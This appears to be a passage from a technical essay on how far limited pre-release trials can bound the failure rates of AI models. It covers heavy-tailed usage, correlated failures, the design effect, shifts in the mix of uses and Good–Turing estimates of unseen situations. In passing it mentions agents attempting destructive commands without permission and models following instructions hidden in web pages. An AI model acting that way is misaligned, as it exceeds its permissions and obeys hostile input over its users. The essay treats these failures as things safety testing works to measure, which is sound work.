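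Queries also vary in how much work they involve. OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* reports that firms at the 95th percentile use 3.5 times as much AI per worker as typical firms, and that the number of messages explains only 36% of the gap. Most of the rest comes from richer and more complex use. Counting queries gives a one-line question the same weight as an hour-long agent task, which has many more opportunities for something to go wrong.

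### A cohort with Pareto usage

The Pareto distribution is a simple model of heavy-tailed usage. The share of users who send more than x queries is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest number anyone sends and the exponent α describes how even the usage is. A lower exponent means more concentration. For α above 1, the most active fraction q of users sends this share of all queries:

q^(1 − 1/α)

With an exponent of 1.2, the top 1% send 0.01^(1/6), or 46%, of the queries.

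If the users in the running example follow this distribution and still average 200 queries in four weeks, the least active send 33 and the median user sends 59. About 88% send fewer than the average. The top 1% each send at least roughly 1,550, and one user in 10,000 sends more than 70,000, presumably using a script.

An exponent of 1.2 lies within the range of the published data. It gives the top fifth of users 76% of the queries, a larger share than at Duke, and the top 2% about half, a smaller share than among WildChat's fiction users. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that workers at the 95th percentile send six times as many messages as the median employee, close to the 6.8 times that the Pareto model predicts. But that ratio is weak evidence about the very heaviest users. If usage were lognormal, meaning that its logarithm followed a bell curve, the same ratio would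 give the top 1% only 11% of the messages, so a developer who wants to know the heaviest users' share has to measure it directly.

If failures occur independently on each query, this unevenness does not change the expected number of failures per query. A one-in-a-million fault is as likely on a script's fifty-thousandth query as on a new user's first. After the trial, the developer can take the total number of queries from the logs and apply the rule of three as before. If the script's queries resemble one another, however, they are not independent, and the effective sample size (the number of independent queries that would provide the same information) is smaller than that total.

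Predicting that total is harder. The average of 200 queries per user depends on a few enormous users, and most cohorts have fewer of them than expected. About five in six cohorts of 10,000 Pareto users would send fewer than the expected 2 million queries. The median cohort would send 1.7 million, and nine in ten would send between 1.5 and 2.6 million. With only 1,000 users, that range would widen to roughly 60% to 145% of the expected volume. A developer who needs a certain number of queries would therefore do better to end the trial when the count reaches that number than to fix an end date in advance.

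### Long sessions and usage caps

Some failures become likely only after a long exchange. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's safeguards are more reliable in short conversations and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, yet respond less safely many messages later. For such a failure, the relevant exposure is a session long enough for the failure to become likely. The basic form of the running example has no such sessions, since every session contains four queries.

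Real sessions vary widely in length. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes 531,044 conversations on Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters, on a single day in October 2022. That is about as many sessions as the running example's cohort has in four weeks. Half of the Chai conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Companion apps probably attract longer conversations than a work assistant does.

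Suppose one user in 10,000 uses the model heavily enough for a certain failure to be possible. The cohort would include one such user on average, with a 37% chance of including none. After release there would be 10,000 of them. A cohort with one heavy user provides only one exposure. If the failure strikes one heavy user in a hundred, it will harm 100 people after release, and a trial would need 3 million randomly chosen users for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

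Three hundred heavy users would give the same chance. The developer would have to recruit them on purpose, because ordinary users are unlikely to become heavy ones. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Bing Copilot users through six months of data and found that individuals changed their habits very little. Those who went on to use it most had behaved differently from the start.

Usage caps can remove long sessions from a trial. Chai allowed non-paying users 70 messages a day, and its data have a spike at conversations of exactly that length. In a cohort with Pareto usage, a cap of 100 queries a day would affect only about one user in 200, but it would cut the number of queries by a third, from 2 million to 1.3 million. This would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.5 to 2.3 per million queries. The lost queries would all come from the heaviest users. If the same cap remains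 after release, nobody can send more queries in a day than the heaviest users in the trial did. If paying customers later get a higher limit, they will have longer sessions than anyone had in the trial.

Analysts can also drop the long sessions. Chai's researchers found that average conversation length kept changing as they added data, because a few very long conversations dominated it, so they calculated the average only from conversations of up to 100 messages. This was sensible for measuring engagement, but a safety team that did the same would discard the sessions in which its safeguards are most likely to fail.

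### Harms that take months

A four-week trial can't reveal a harm that takes three months of use to develop, however many people take part. Ten thousand people over four weeks supply 40,000 user-weeks, about as many as 769 people over a year, but the two are equivalent only if the risk is the same every week. For a harm that builds up gradually, such as emotional dependence, the risk in the first month may be close to zero. Even a longer trial might contain cases that nobody notices, since risk that becomes clear only over time is, according to OpenAI, a difficult, long-term challenge to recognise.

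Usage in the first weeks may also be untypical. Chatterji and colleagues found that daily messages per active user grew over time among ChatGPT users from every sign-up quarter. A short trial would miss this growth. But people who signed up earlier used ChatGPT more, and a cohort of enthusiasts may start at a level of use that the public takes months to reach.

Drug regulators have a standard for this problem. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), which regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan agreed on, sets out how many patients companies should treat, and for how long, before applying for approval. It covers drugs that people take for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions.

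| Length of treatment | Patients | Upper bound after no cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any, including short-term | About 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| Six months | 300 to 600 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| One year | 100 | 3 in 100 |

The guideline gives the bound of 3% for a year without a serious adverse event, and the other bounds follow from the rule of three. It requires fewer patients to be treated for longer periods because most side effects first appear, and are most frequent, within the first few months. Some patients must continue for a year in case a serious effect appears late or becomes more frequent with time. Under the guideline, companies are not expected to characterise effects that occur in fewer than one patient in 1,000.

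Drug companies need to test more patients, or treat them for longer, if they have a specific reason to fear a late effect, such as evidence from animal studies or a related drug. They may also need to if the benefit is small or if healthy people will take the drug to prevent disease. General-purpose chatbots resemble these exceptions in some ways. Most of their users are healthy, and OpenAI has already reported both emotional attachment and weaker safeguards in long conversations.

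The drug standard would not be strict enough for a product with 100 million users, because a harm that affects 3% of them within a year would reach 3 million people. But the guideline also has a separate requirement for duration, which a large number of short-term patients cannot meet. The running example has more than six times the guideline's 1,500 people, yet nobody in it reaches the second month.

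A developer could keep observing the cohort after the wider release, but many members would stop using the model. At Duke, Yeh and colleagues found that 45.9% of the users they could follow that long were active in the sixth month after they started. At that rate, a developer would have to start with about 650 people to have 300 left, and the running example's 10,000 would shrink to about 4,600. If none of these came to harm, the upper bound would be about one in 1,500 long-term users. The developer would have this result only four weeks before the first members of the public had used the model for as long.

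By then the developer may have replaced the model. OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra between September and November 2026, whereas a drug usually keeps the same active ingredient for as long as it is on sale. Someone who uses ChatGPT for half a year may talk to several models, and a trial of any one of them cannot measure their combined effect.

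## Correlated users and failures that come in bursts

Many failures can happen to any user but are far more likely for some than for others. For such a failure, the effective sample size is between the number of users and the number of queries, depending on how similar each user's queries are to one another.

An accountant may ask a model to tidy the same kind of spreadsheet every morning. If the layout leads the model to delete a column on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday. Another month of the same task adds little evidence if Monday goes well. Colleagues often share a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that an organisation places before every conversation, and one badly worded line in it can cause the same failure for all of them. When a prompt spreads online, strangers send similar queries for as long as people keep copying it.

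Agents add further sources of correlation. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that every step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, and that safety checks can fail together if they rely on the same language model. Agents that exchange messages can also mislead one another, even when no single message is openly malicious. The paper lists estimating safety bounds from such dependent records as an open problem.

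Failures also cluster in conventional software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews several reasons, including that successive inputs may drift into a region where the program fails and stay there, or that a first failure may corrupt the program's internal state and make the next more likely. A long conversation with a chatbot can go wrong in the second way, because an early mistake remains in the text the model uses to produce later answers.

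### The design effect

A *cluster* is a group of similar exposures, such as all the queries from one user. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two exposures from the same cluster. It is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if they always match. For a rare failure, ρ is almost exactly the probability that a second query from the same user fails, given that the first one did. With ρ = 0.05, that probability is one in twenty, even if only one query in a million fails overall.

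To see what this does to a count of failures, score each failure as 1 and each harmless exposure as 0. Each score has variance p(1 − p). The total for a cluster of m exposures has m such variances, plus a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) = mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the exposures were independent, only the first term would remain. The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. When medical researchers plan a trial that assigns whole clinics, rather than single patients, to a treatment, they multiply the number of patients an ordinary trial would need by the design effect. After a trial, dividing the number of exposures by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

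In the running example, m is 200. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, so the 2 million queries have an effective sample size of about 183,000.

Clusters of unequal size make matters worse. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give this version of the formula:

1 + [(CV² + 1)m̄ − 1]ρ

where m̄ is the average cluster size and CV is the standard deviation of cluster sizes divided by that average. They recommend allowing for unequal sizes if the CV exceeds 0.23. With a CV of 1, the design effect in the running example would rise from 11 to 21. When usage is heavy-tailed, the very largest users dominate the result. A single user who sent 70,000 of the 2 million queries would add more than 120 to the design effect.

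### The chance of seeing nothing

Calculating the chance of seeing no failures requires a model of how risk varies between users. The effective sample size of 183,000 is not enough, because it is based on the design effect, which *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials* defines as a ratio of variances. Without such a model, there is no justification for putting 183,000 into the zero-failure formula, which would give an 83% chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure.

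The *beta-binomial* model gives each user a personal failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average rate is α/(α + β), and ρ is 1/(α + β + 1). For an average of one in a million and ρ = 0.05, α + β must be 19 and α must be 0.000019. The chance that all m of a user's queries end harmlessly is

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next query is harmless, given that all the earlier ones were. A user's first query has a one in a million chance of failing. After 199 harmless queries, the user is probably not one of the few vulnerable users, and the chance that the next query fails has fallen to about one in 11 million. Later queries therefore add much less evidence than the first ones.

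For 200 queries, the product is about 47 in a million below 1. Raising it to the power of 10,000, the number of users, gives a 63% chance that the trial contains no failures, compared with 13.5% if all queries were independent. A trial of only 469,000 independent queries would give the same 63% chance. Correlation therefore reduces the effective number of queries about fourfold, less than the elevenfold reduction implied by the design effect.

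The two figures differ because one depends on an average over affected users and the other on an average over failures. The expected number of failures is still two, but the expected number of users with any failure is only 0.47, so an affected user has 4.3 failures on average. The chance of seeing no failures depends only on how many users are affected, not on how many failures each one has. The variance depends heavily on users with many failures. A randomly chosen failure belongs to a user who has about eleven failures on average, and this average is the design effect. Similarly, in a school with one class of 50 and five classes of 10, the average class has 17 pupils, but the average pupil is in a class of 30.

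Very heavy users add little to the chance of seeing a failure. In this model, the user with 70,000 queries adds only about as much as 3.3 users with 200 queries each. If usage followed the Pareto distribution from the previous section, with the same average of 200 queries per user, the chance of seeing no failures would rise from 63% to about 73%.

### Failures in bursts

The same reasoning works without a beta distribution. Suppose failures arrive in bursts with an average of b failures each, and the bursts are independent of one another. If n exposures produce np failures on average, they produce np/b bursts on average. A trial has no failures only if it has no bursts, and by the reasoning behind the zero-failure formula the chance of that is

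e^(−np/b)

With b = 4.3, this gives 63%, the same as the beta-binomial model. If a faulty shared prompt or a retrying agent produces ten failures at a time, the chance of no failures in the running example's trial is e^(−0.2), or 82%. With bursts of ten, the upper bound after a clean trial rises tenfold, to 3b/n. The design effect equals b if all bursts are the same size. Otherwise it is larger than b, and using it in place of b in the zero-failure formula overstates the chance of a miss.

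Bursts also change how repeated failures should be interpreted. If failures were independent, the cohort would have about one chance in 20,000 of seeing a one-in-a-million failure ten times. If they always come in tens, the chance is 18%, so a developer who waits for ten occurrences before acting will reach that threshold more often. But those ten occurrences are a single event, and treating them as one burst gives an upper bound of 24 failures per million queries, compared with 8.5 if they are treated as independent. Logs should therefore record how many separate users or prompts produced the failures, as well as the total.

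### When the organisation is the unit

Suppose the 10,000 users belong to 50 organisations with 200 users each, so that each organisation sends 40,000 queries. If ρ is still 0.05 but now applies to any two queries from the same organisation, the design effect is about 2,000 and the effective sample size is 1,000. The beta-binomial model gives a 99.3% chance of seeing no failures. Only about one trial in 140 would have any failures, and those trials would have 274 on average.

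Colleagues' queries are probably less alike than those of a single person, so a ρ of 0.05 may be too high here. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* reports that smaller clusters tend to have a higher ρ in medical data. But even with ρ = 0.001, the chance of seeing no failures would be 83%, because each cluster is so large. The upper bounds in the table below assume a trial without failures.

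| Assumption | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure | Upper bound per million queries | Failures per week after release at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent queries | 13.5% | 1.5 | 7,500 |
| 10,000 users, ρ = 0.05 | 63% | 6.4 | 32,000 |
| Bursts averaging 10 failures | 82% | 15 | 75,000 |
| 50 organisations, ρ = 0.001 | 83% | 16 | 81,000 |
| 50 organisations, ρ = 0.05 | 99.3% | 410 | 2.1 million |

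In the extreme case, a failure depends entirely on something that everyone in an organisation shares, such as a system prompt or a connected database. A second user in the same organisation then adds no evidence, so the trial has only 50 exposures, one for each organisation. If none of them fails, up to 5.8% of organisations could still be at risk. The developer would need about 3,000 organisations for a 95% chance of including at least one with a trigger that one in a thousand has. On the same basis, if no failures appeared in a preview with the 20 partners that received GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper bound would be 14%. With Glasswing's roughly 200 partners, it would be 1.5%.

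For failures that depend on a person's own habits or health, the user remains the unit of analysis, even inside a company. A prompt that spreads online links users from many organisations over a few days, so the failures it causes cluster neither by user nor by company. To find such a burst, the developer has to group failures by the text of the prompt.

### How much a doubt about independence costs

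A developer seldom knows whether exposures are correlated, but the calculations so far assume either that they are or that they aren't. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how doubt about whether tests are independent should affect an assessor's confidence in software. Salako and Zhao extend the method in their paper on possibly correlated tests.

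Both papers use a model that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973. The software fails any one test with probability x, and after a failure it fails the next test with probability λ. The tests are independent if λ equals x, and positively correlated if λ is higher. Failures then come in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − λ), so when failures are rare, a λ of 0.9 corresponds to bursts of ten. The chance that all n tests succeed is

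(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n−1)

When λ = x, this equals (1 − x)^n. When λ = 1, it equals 1 − x for any number of tests. If software fails one test in 10,000 on average but all its tests share the same outcome, it has a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests in a row.

The assessor states some beliefs before testing begins, including the probability that the software has reached a target failure rate and the probability that its tests are positively correlated. The method then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior distribution fitting those beliefs would justify after the tests.

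In one example, an assessor is 75% sure that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below one in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, every clean test raises confidence. With any doubt about independence, confidence rises at first but eventually falls to zero. Confidence falls because even software with a rate of one in 100,000 should fail sooner or later if its tests are independent. After enough clean tests, perfect correlation becomes the better explanation, and it is compatible with a rate above the target.

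Even a small doubt about independence can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure probability. Assuming the tests are independent, Salako and Zhao calculate a bound of 4.7 in 100,000 after 100,000 tests without a failure, at 99% confidence. If the assessor gives positive correlation a prior probability of just 0.35%, they report that the bound rises to 1 in 10, more than 2,000 times as high.

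Assuming independence does less harm if the software might have no faults. A faultless program could also produce an endless clean record, so clean tests no longer undermine confidence, but they cannot remove all doubt. With a 70% prior probability that the software is faultless and a 5% probability that the tests are positively correlated, the paper's formula limits confidence to about 93%. Salako and Zhao apply this case to a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor. They do not expect software for self-driving cars to be faultless, because it relies on machine learning, and the same reasoning applies to a chatbot.

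Independence is also a reasonable approximation early in testing. The first paper compares three assessors, each of whom gave a 5% probability to positive correlation and another 5% to negative correlation, where a failure makes another one less likely straight afterwards. At first, their confidence was almost the same as if they had assumed independence. The difference grew later, and it took longest to appear for the assessor who was most confident at the start. The possibility of negative correlation had no noticeable effect, because a long run without failures is evidence against it.

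A few failures can help the assessor gain confidence in the system. Perfectly correlated tests would all have succeeded or all have failed, so a mixture of outcomes rules out this worst case. If the assessor's initial doubts were not too strong, confidence can then approach certainty as further tests succeed, though each failure greatly increases the number of tests required.

These worst-case results assign all of a small doubt about independence to perfect correlation. A developer with good reason to believe that bursts rarely exceed ten failures can use the burst model and accept a tenfold loss instead of a 2,000-fold one. In the Klotz model, each outcome depends directly only on the previous one, so it suits one agent's successive tasks better than a service that interleaves queries from thousands of people. But with any cohort, a developer cannot tell from a clean record whether the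 AI model is safe or whether all the users happened to be alike in some way that avoided the failure.

### Estimating ρ from other events

A developer cannot estimate ρ with no failures, but even the first few are informative. If queries were independent, two failures would come from the same user in only one case in 10,000, so such a pair is strong evidence of clustering. Isolated failures suggest less clustering. In the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.05, only 37% of affected users have exactly one failure. If three users are affected and each has one failure, the developer can already doubt that ρ is as high as 0.05, because the model would produce this result only about 5% of the time.

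Values of ρ from other fields are only a limited guide. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most between 0 and 0.20, but values for rare outcomes are usually lower. For maternal deaths, the Brazilian study quotes estimates from five trials analysed in *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes* (Pagel, Prost and colleagues, 2011). They ranged from 0 to 0.00051, and Pagel and colleagues considered estimates for such rare outcomes unreliable. A value that small can still matter in large clusters, since a ρ of 0.0005 gives a design effect of 21 with 40,000 queries per organisation.

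The developer's own logs are a better source, because they contain failures that are more common. Suppose the model gives a mildly inappropriate answer once in 1,000 queries, and these answers have a ρ of 0.05 within users. The same ρ may not apply to a one-in-a-million failure, because ρ depends on the failure rate. Researchers also measure clustering by k, the standard deviation of users' failure rates divided by the average rate. Rutterford and colleagues recommend ρ for yes-or-no outcomes unless the proportion is very small, as it is here. For a rare failure, ρ is approximately k²p, where p is the failure rate. The common failure has a k of about 7. If the one-in-a-million failure has the same k, its ρ is only 0.00005 and the design effect is 1.01, so the correlation hardly matters.

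So the same data imply either an elevenfold loss or almost none, depending on whether ρ or k carries over to the second failure. That depends on why the second failure is rarer. If it needs the same kind of trigger as the first but only a thousandth as many users have that trigger, those users fail just as often and ρ stays at 0.05. If the same users are vulnerable to both failures but each has the serious one a thousand times less often, k stays the same. A leaked password that depends on one faulty database connection is an example of the first case, and an occasional random slip is an example of the second. If the mechanism is unknown, it is safer to assume the higher ρ.

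Near-misses, such as a harmful answer that a filter blocks or a destructive command that an agent attempts without permission, may resemble the serious failure more closely. They can also be used to estimate the burst size, b, directly. If 120 blocked commands came from 30 users, b is about four, and the upper bound for a clean trial rises from 1.5 to about 6 per million. The estimate applies only to trials of similar length, because longer use gives each user more time to add to a burst.

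However, near-misses may cluster more than the harm they precede. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for the Brazilian Multicenter Study on Preterm Birth (EMIP)* found that ρ for how doctors in Brazilian hospitals managed preterm labour averaged ten times the study's overall mean. Medical studies generally find higher ρ for steps in care than for patients' outcomes, presumably because a hospital applies the same routines to all its patients. An organisation's permissions could likewise make blocked commands look more clustered than damage.

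The value of ρ also depends on how it is estimated. Some statistical models report it on a logistic scale, and *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* found much larger values on that scale for clinical events among people with diabetes. Those values can't be used in the design-effect formula above. Even on the right scale, estimates are often very imprecise, especially with few clusters, according to *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*, so 50 organisations may be too few to estimate ρ precisely.

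A developer who can't estimate ρ precisely can reduce its effect by admitting more users for a shorter time. For example, 40,000 users would also send 2 million queries in one week. With ρ = 0.05, the chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure would then be 37% instead of 63%, but a week is far too short to reveal harms that build up gradually.

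## Situations the cohort seldom or never meets

Adding users provides evidence only about the situations they bring with them. A *context* is a kind of situation in which people use the model, such as a topic, a language, a set of tools or a type of user. If each context i makes up a share w_i of all queries and the model fails in it at a rate f_i, the overall failure rate is

p = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + w_3 f_3 + …

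The same overall failure rate can come from a common context in which the model hardly ever fails or from a rare one in which it fails nearly every time. Suppose one query in 10 million asks the model to merge the files of two hospital patients with the same name, and the model confuses the patients half the time. In the running example, the expected number of such queries in the trial is 0.2, so the chance that the cohort sends at least one is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. The chance of seeing a failure is only 9.5%, because the model handles half of these queries correctly. After release, the public sends 500 of them a week, and the model confuses the patients in 250.

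If the cohort's queries are a random sample of future use, the rule of three still holds, and a trial with no failures puts an upper bound of 1.5 per million on the overall failure rate, whatever the mix of contexts. The patient files add only 0.05 per million to that rate. But the trial gives much weaker bounds on the failure rate within a rare context, because few of its queries come from that context.

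| Context's share of use | Expected queries in the trial | Queries per week after release | Upper bound within the context if none of the expected queries fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20,000 | 50 million | 0.015% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 500,000 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 50,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | 5,000 | 78% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2 (usually none) | 500 | 100% |

### When the mix changes

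The bound on the overall rate depends on the mix staying the same. Let w_i′ be a context's share after release, and suppose that no context's share grows more than W-fold. If the model's failure rate within each context stays the same, the new overall rate is

p′ = w_1′ f_1 + w_2′ f_2 + … ≤ W(w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + …) = Wp

The upper bound therefore also grows at most W-fold, from 3/n to 3W/n. For example, a cohort of software engineers might ask about medicines in one query out of 1,000, while the public does so in one out of 50. If no other context's share of queries grows by a larger factor, W is 20 and the bound rises from 1.5 to 30 per million, or 150,000 failures a week.

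Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out this correction for systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency, and showed that it amounts to discarding tests until the rest match the new mix. With a W of 20, the 2 million queries count as only 100,000. The trial can't bound the failure rate in a context that never occurred in it, because the model might fail there every time. The upper bound on the overall rate must therefore include that context's entire share of future use.

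In one example, 3,000 tests across five classes produce no failures, but only six of the tests are in the smallest class. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% if real use has the same mix. If the smallest class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of use, W is 51, and the simple correction multiplies the bound by W to give 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%. Adding 300 tests of that class would have kept the bound at 0.22%.

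The W-fold increase is a worst case, in which all the risk lies in the context whose share of use grows most. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) calculated the average increase for a program with three equal blocks of code. One block ran in 1% of the tests but runs in half of real use, so W is 50. If every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault, the bound rises only 17-fold on average. Developers of language models have no similar basis for assuming that risk is spread evenly over contexts.

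A developer with an older model in public use can estimate W by comparing its logs with the cohort's, but the estimate depends on how contexts are defined. Spanish might double its share while medical questions in Spanish grow twentyfold. If the model fails mainly on those questions, treating all Spanish use as one context hides the problem. Engineers who test vehicles can define contexts very narrowly. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give an example of a "slice" of driving: a junction with traffic lights, in a city, on a dry day, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one version of the software. Driving slightly outside that speed range belongs to another slice.

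### Estimating how much use is still unseen

Although a trial provides no examples from contexts it missed, it does help estimate how large their combined share is. The method, *Good–Turing estimation*, comes from Alan Turing's codebreaking work during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the number of contexts that occurred exactly once, divided by the number of queries:

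unseen share ≈ (contexts seen once) / n

This works because a context with share w has probability nw(1 − w)^(n−1) of occurring exactly once in n queries. Dividing by n leaves w(1 − w)^(n−1), the context's share multiplied by the chance that n − 1 queries would all miss it. Adding this up over all contexts gives the expected share of use that a trial one query shorter would miss.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) illustrates the unseen share with four possible items, a, b, c and d, and the sample b, c, b. The unseen share is the combined probability of a and d. Only c occurred exactly once in the three draws, so the Good–Turing estimate is one third. With such a small sample, the estimate could be far off.

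In the running example, suppose the developer sorts the 2 million queries by language, topic and tools, and 40,000 of the resulting contexts occur only once. Those 40,000 queries are 2% of the sample, so an estimated 2% of future use, or about 100 million queries a week, lies in contexts the cohort never met. For a random sample of n queries, Rajaraman and colleagues report that this estimate is off by at most 1/n on average and has a mean squared error of at most about 0.62/n. With 2 million queries, the typical error is no more than 0.06 percentage points.

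That is accurate enough to distinguish 2% from 3%, but not one in a million from one in 10 million. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no method can reliably estimate a very small unseen share with a small relative error without assumptions about how common the contexts are. If no context occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, even though the muddled patient files may still exist.

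Repeated queries also distort the estimate. If someone sends four queries about an obscure hobby in one session, that context no longer counts as seen once, even though nobody else in the cohort has brought it up. A developer can reduce this problem by counting the users who bring up each context instead of the queries about it.

The choice of contexts matters even more. The estimate is close to 100% if every distinct query is its own context, because nearly all of them occur once, and zero if all queries belong to one context. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the effect with data from motion sensors that two people wore during 14 activities. Dividing the activities by the sensor's tilt produced 44 states, and dividing them again by the intensity of movement produced 78. At each step, a larger share of the data fell into states with too few examples. With still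 finer divisions, about 95% of use was in states with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues found the same percentage when they sorted 275 hospital admissions by main diagnosis, and they take this as a sign that the method works across fields. The match may not mean much, because a few hundred admissions with many different diagnoses will leave most diagnoses with few cases. Contexts are useful for a safety estimate if the model fails at roughly the same rate throughout each one.

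A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by classifying failures instead of contexts. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The developer decides what counts as new, and could include any failure that the fixes already in place would not have prevented. If the trial in the running example revealed twelve kinds of failure, five of them only once, the Good–Turing estimate would be 2.5 failures of a new kind per million queries, or 12,500 such failures a week at first after release.

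Li and colleagues also give a method that remains valid however often developers check their results. An ordinary 95% bound does not, because developers may stop testing as soon as the results look good. The method treats testing as a series of bets against the claim that new kinds of failure are still common. The bettor gains a little money after each session without a new kind of failure and loses some when one appears. Once the bettor has won enough, the developer can reject the claim. On records of real coding agents, the method gave lower upper bounds than a simple Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated looks. The basic version assumes that test sessions are a random sample of use after release, but Li and colleagues extend it to a different mix of tasks.

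### Koopman's argument about rare causes

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, argues in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) that fixing whatever a trial reveals, as developers usually plan to do, may achieve very little. He imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and a company that tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the company will see each about ten times and can fix them all. If there are 100,000, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, it will see only 1% of them. Fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

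The same contrast appears in the running example if the overall failure rate is one in 100,000 and the developer fixes every cause found in the trial.

| | Ten causes | 100,000 causes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each cause | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| Expected failures in the trial | 20 | 20 |
| Different causes seen | 8.6 | 20 |
| Causes seen exactly once | 2.7 | 20 |
| Failures per week after release, without repairs | 50,000 | 50,000 |
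| Failures per week after release, with repairs | 6,800 | 49,990 |

Both trials produce 20 failures, but they differ in the number of causes seen exactly once. Dividing that number by 2 million gives the Good–Turing estimate of the failure rate that will remain after the repairs, which is 1.35 per million with ten causes and still 10 per million with 100,000 causes. If almost every failure in a trial has a different cause, fixing them one by one will probably lower the failure rate very little.

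An older result in software reliability offers a partial reply to Koopman. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a limit on the failure rate that depends only on the initial number of faults and the time in use. Bishop later derived it for separate tests. A fault with rate λ survives T tests and then causes a failure on the next with probability

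λ(1 − λ)^T

A fault is unlikely to go undetected through T tests and then cause a failure on the next one, because testing usually reveals common faults and rare ones seldom cause failures. The probability of this happening is highest when λ, the fault's chance of causing a failure on each test, is 1/(T + 1), and even then it is below 1/(eT). With N faults and immediate, perfect repairs, the failure rate after T tests is therefore below N/(eT), however rare the individual faults are.

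In Koopman's first case, this limit guarantees at least 27 million miles between surprises after a billion miles of testing, compared with 1 million at the start. In his second, it guarantees only 27,000 miles, which is useless because the car was already better than that. The limit is an answer to his argument only if the number of faults is fairly small, and nobody knows that number for a general-purpose chatbot.

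Koopman's two cars have the same overall failure rate, and his argument is about how much repairs can reduce it. A commenter on *What's hard about long tails* correctly notes that a large number of possible failures doesn't make failure likely, but this doesn't answer Koopman's argument. The commenter's preference for solutions that generalise is a better reply. If a thousand rare failures share one weakness, such as a tendency to follow instructions hidden in web pages, retraining the model against a few of them may also remove many that nobody has seen.

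Koopman doubts that this can be relied on. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he notes that a school district tried without success to help Waymo's robotaxis learn to stop for school buses. He adds that many dangerous cases combine ordinary things. A car at a stop sign should stop and then drive on if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole, but wait if a road worker is holding it. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he recommended that cars also learn to recognise when something is unfamiliar, so that they can stay safe without knowing what it is. He now accepts that catching "enough" rare cases may suffice, though he expects that to take robotaxis at least another decade. For an AI model, a filter on harmful answers or a person who must approve destructive commands could similarly reduce harm from causes nobody has identified.

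Bishop's limit also assumes a stable mix of uses. He illustrates this assumption with field data on a commercial teleswitch, whose reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use. He suggests the switch may have moved from field trials to full operation at that point.

### What a limited release leaves out

Some situations never arise in a trial because of how the developer set it up, and collecting more queries from the same cohort won't add them. Vetting removes people who intend to misuse the model, which makes the trial safer but leaves their requests out of the evidence. Legal or commercial limits may exclude whole countries and the languages spoken there. Suppose 5% of public queries are in languages that nobody in the cohort uses, and the model fails on one in 10,000 of them. Queries in these languages alone would produce 25,000 failures a week, more than three times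 the apparent upper limit of 7,500 from a trial with no failures.

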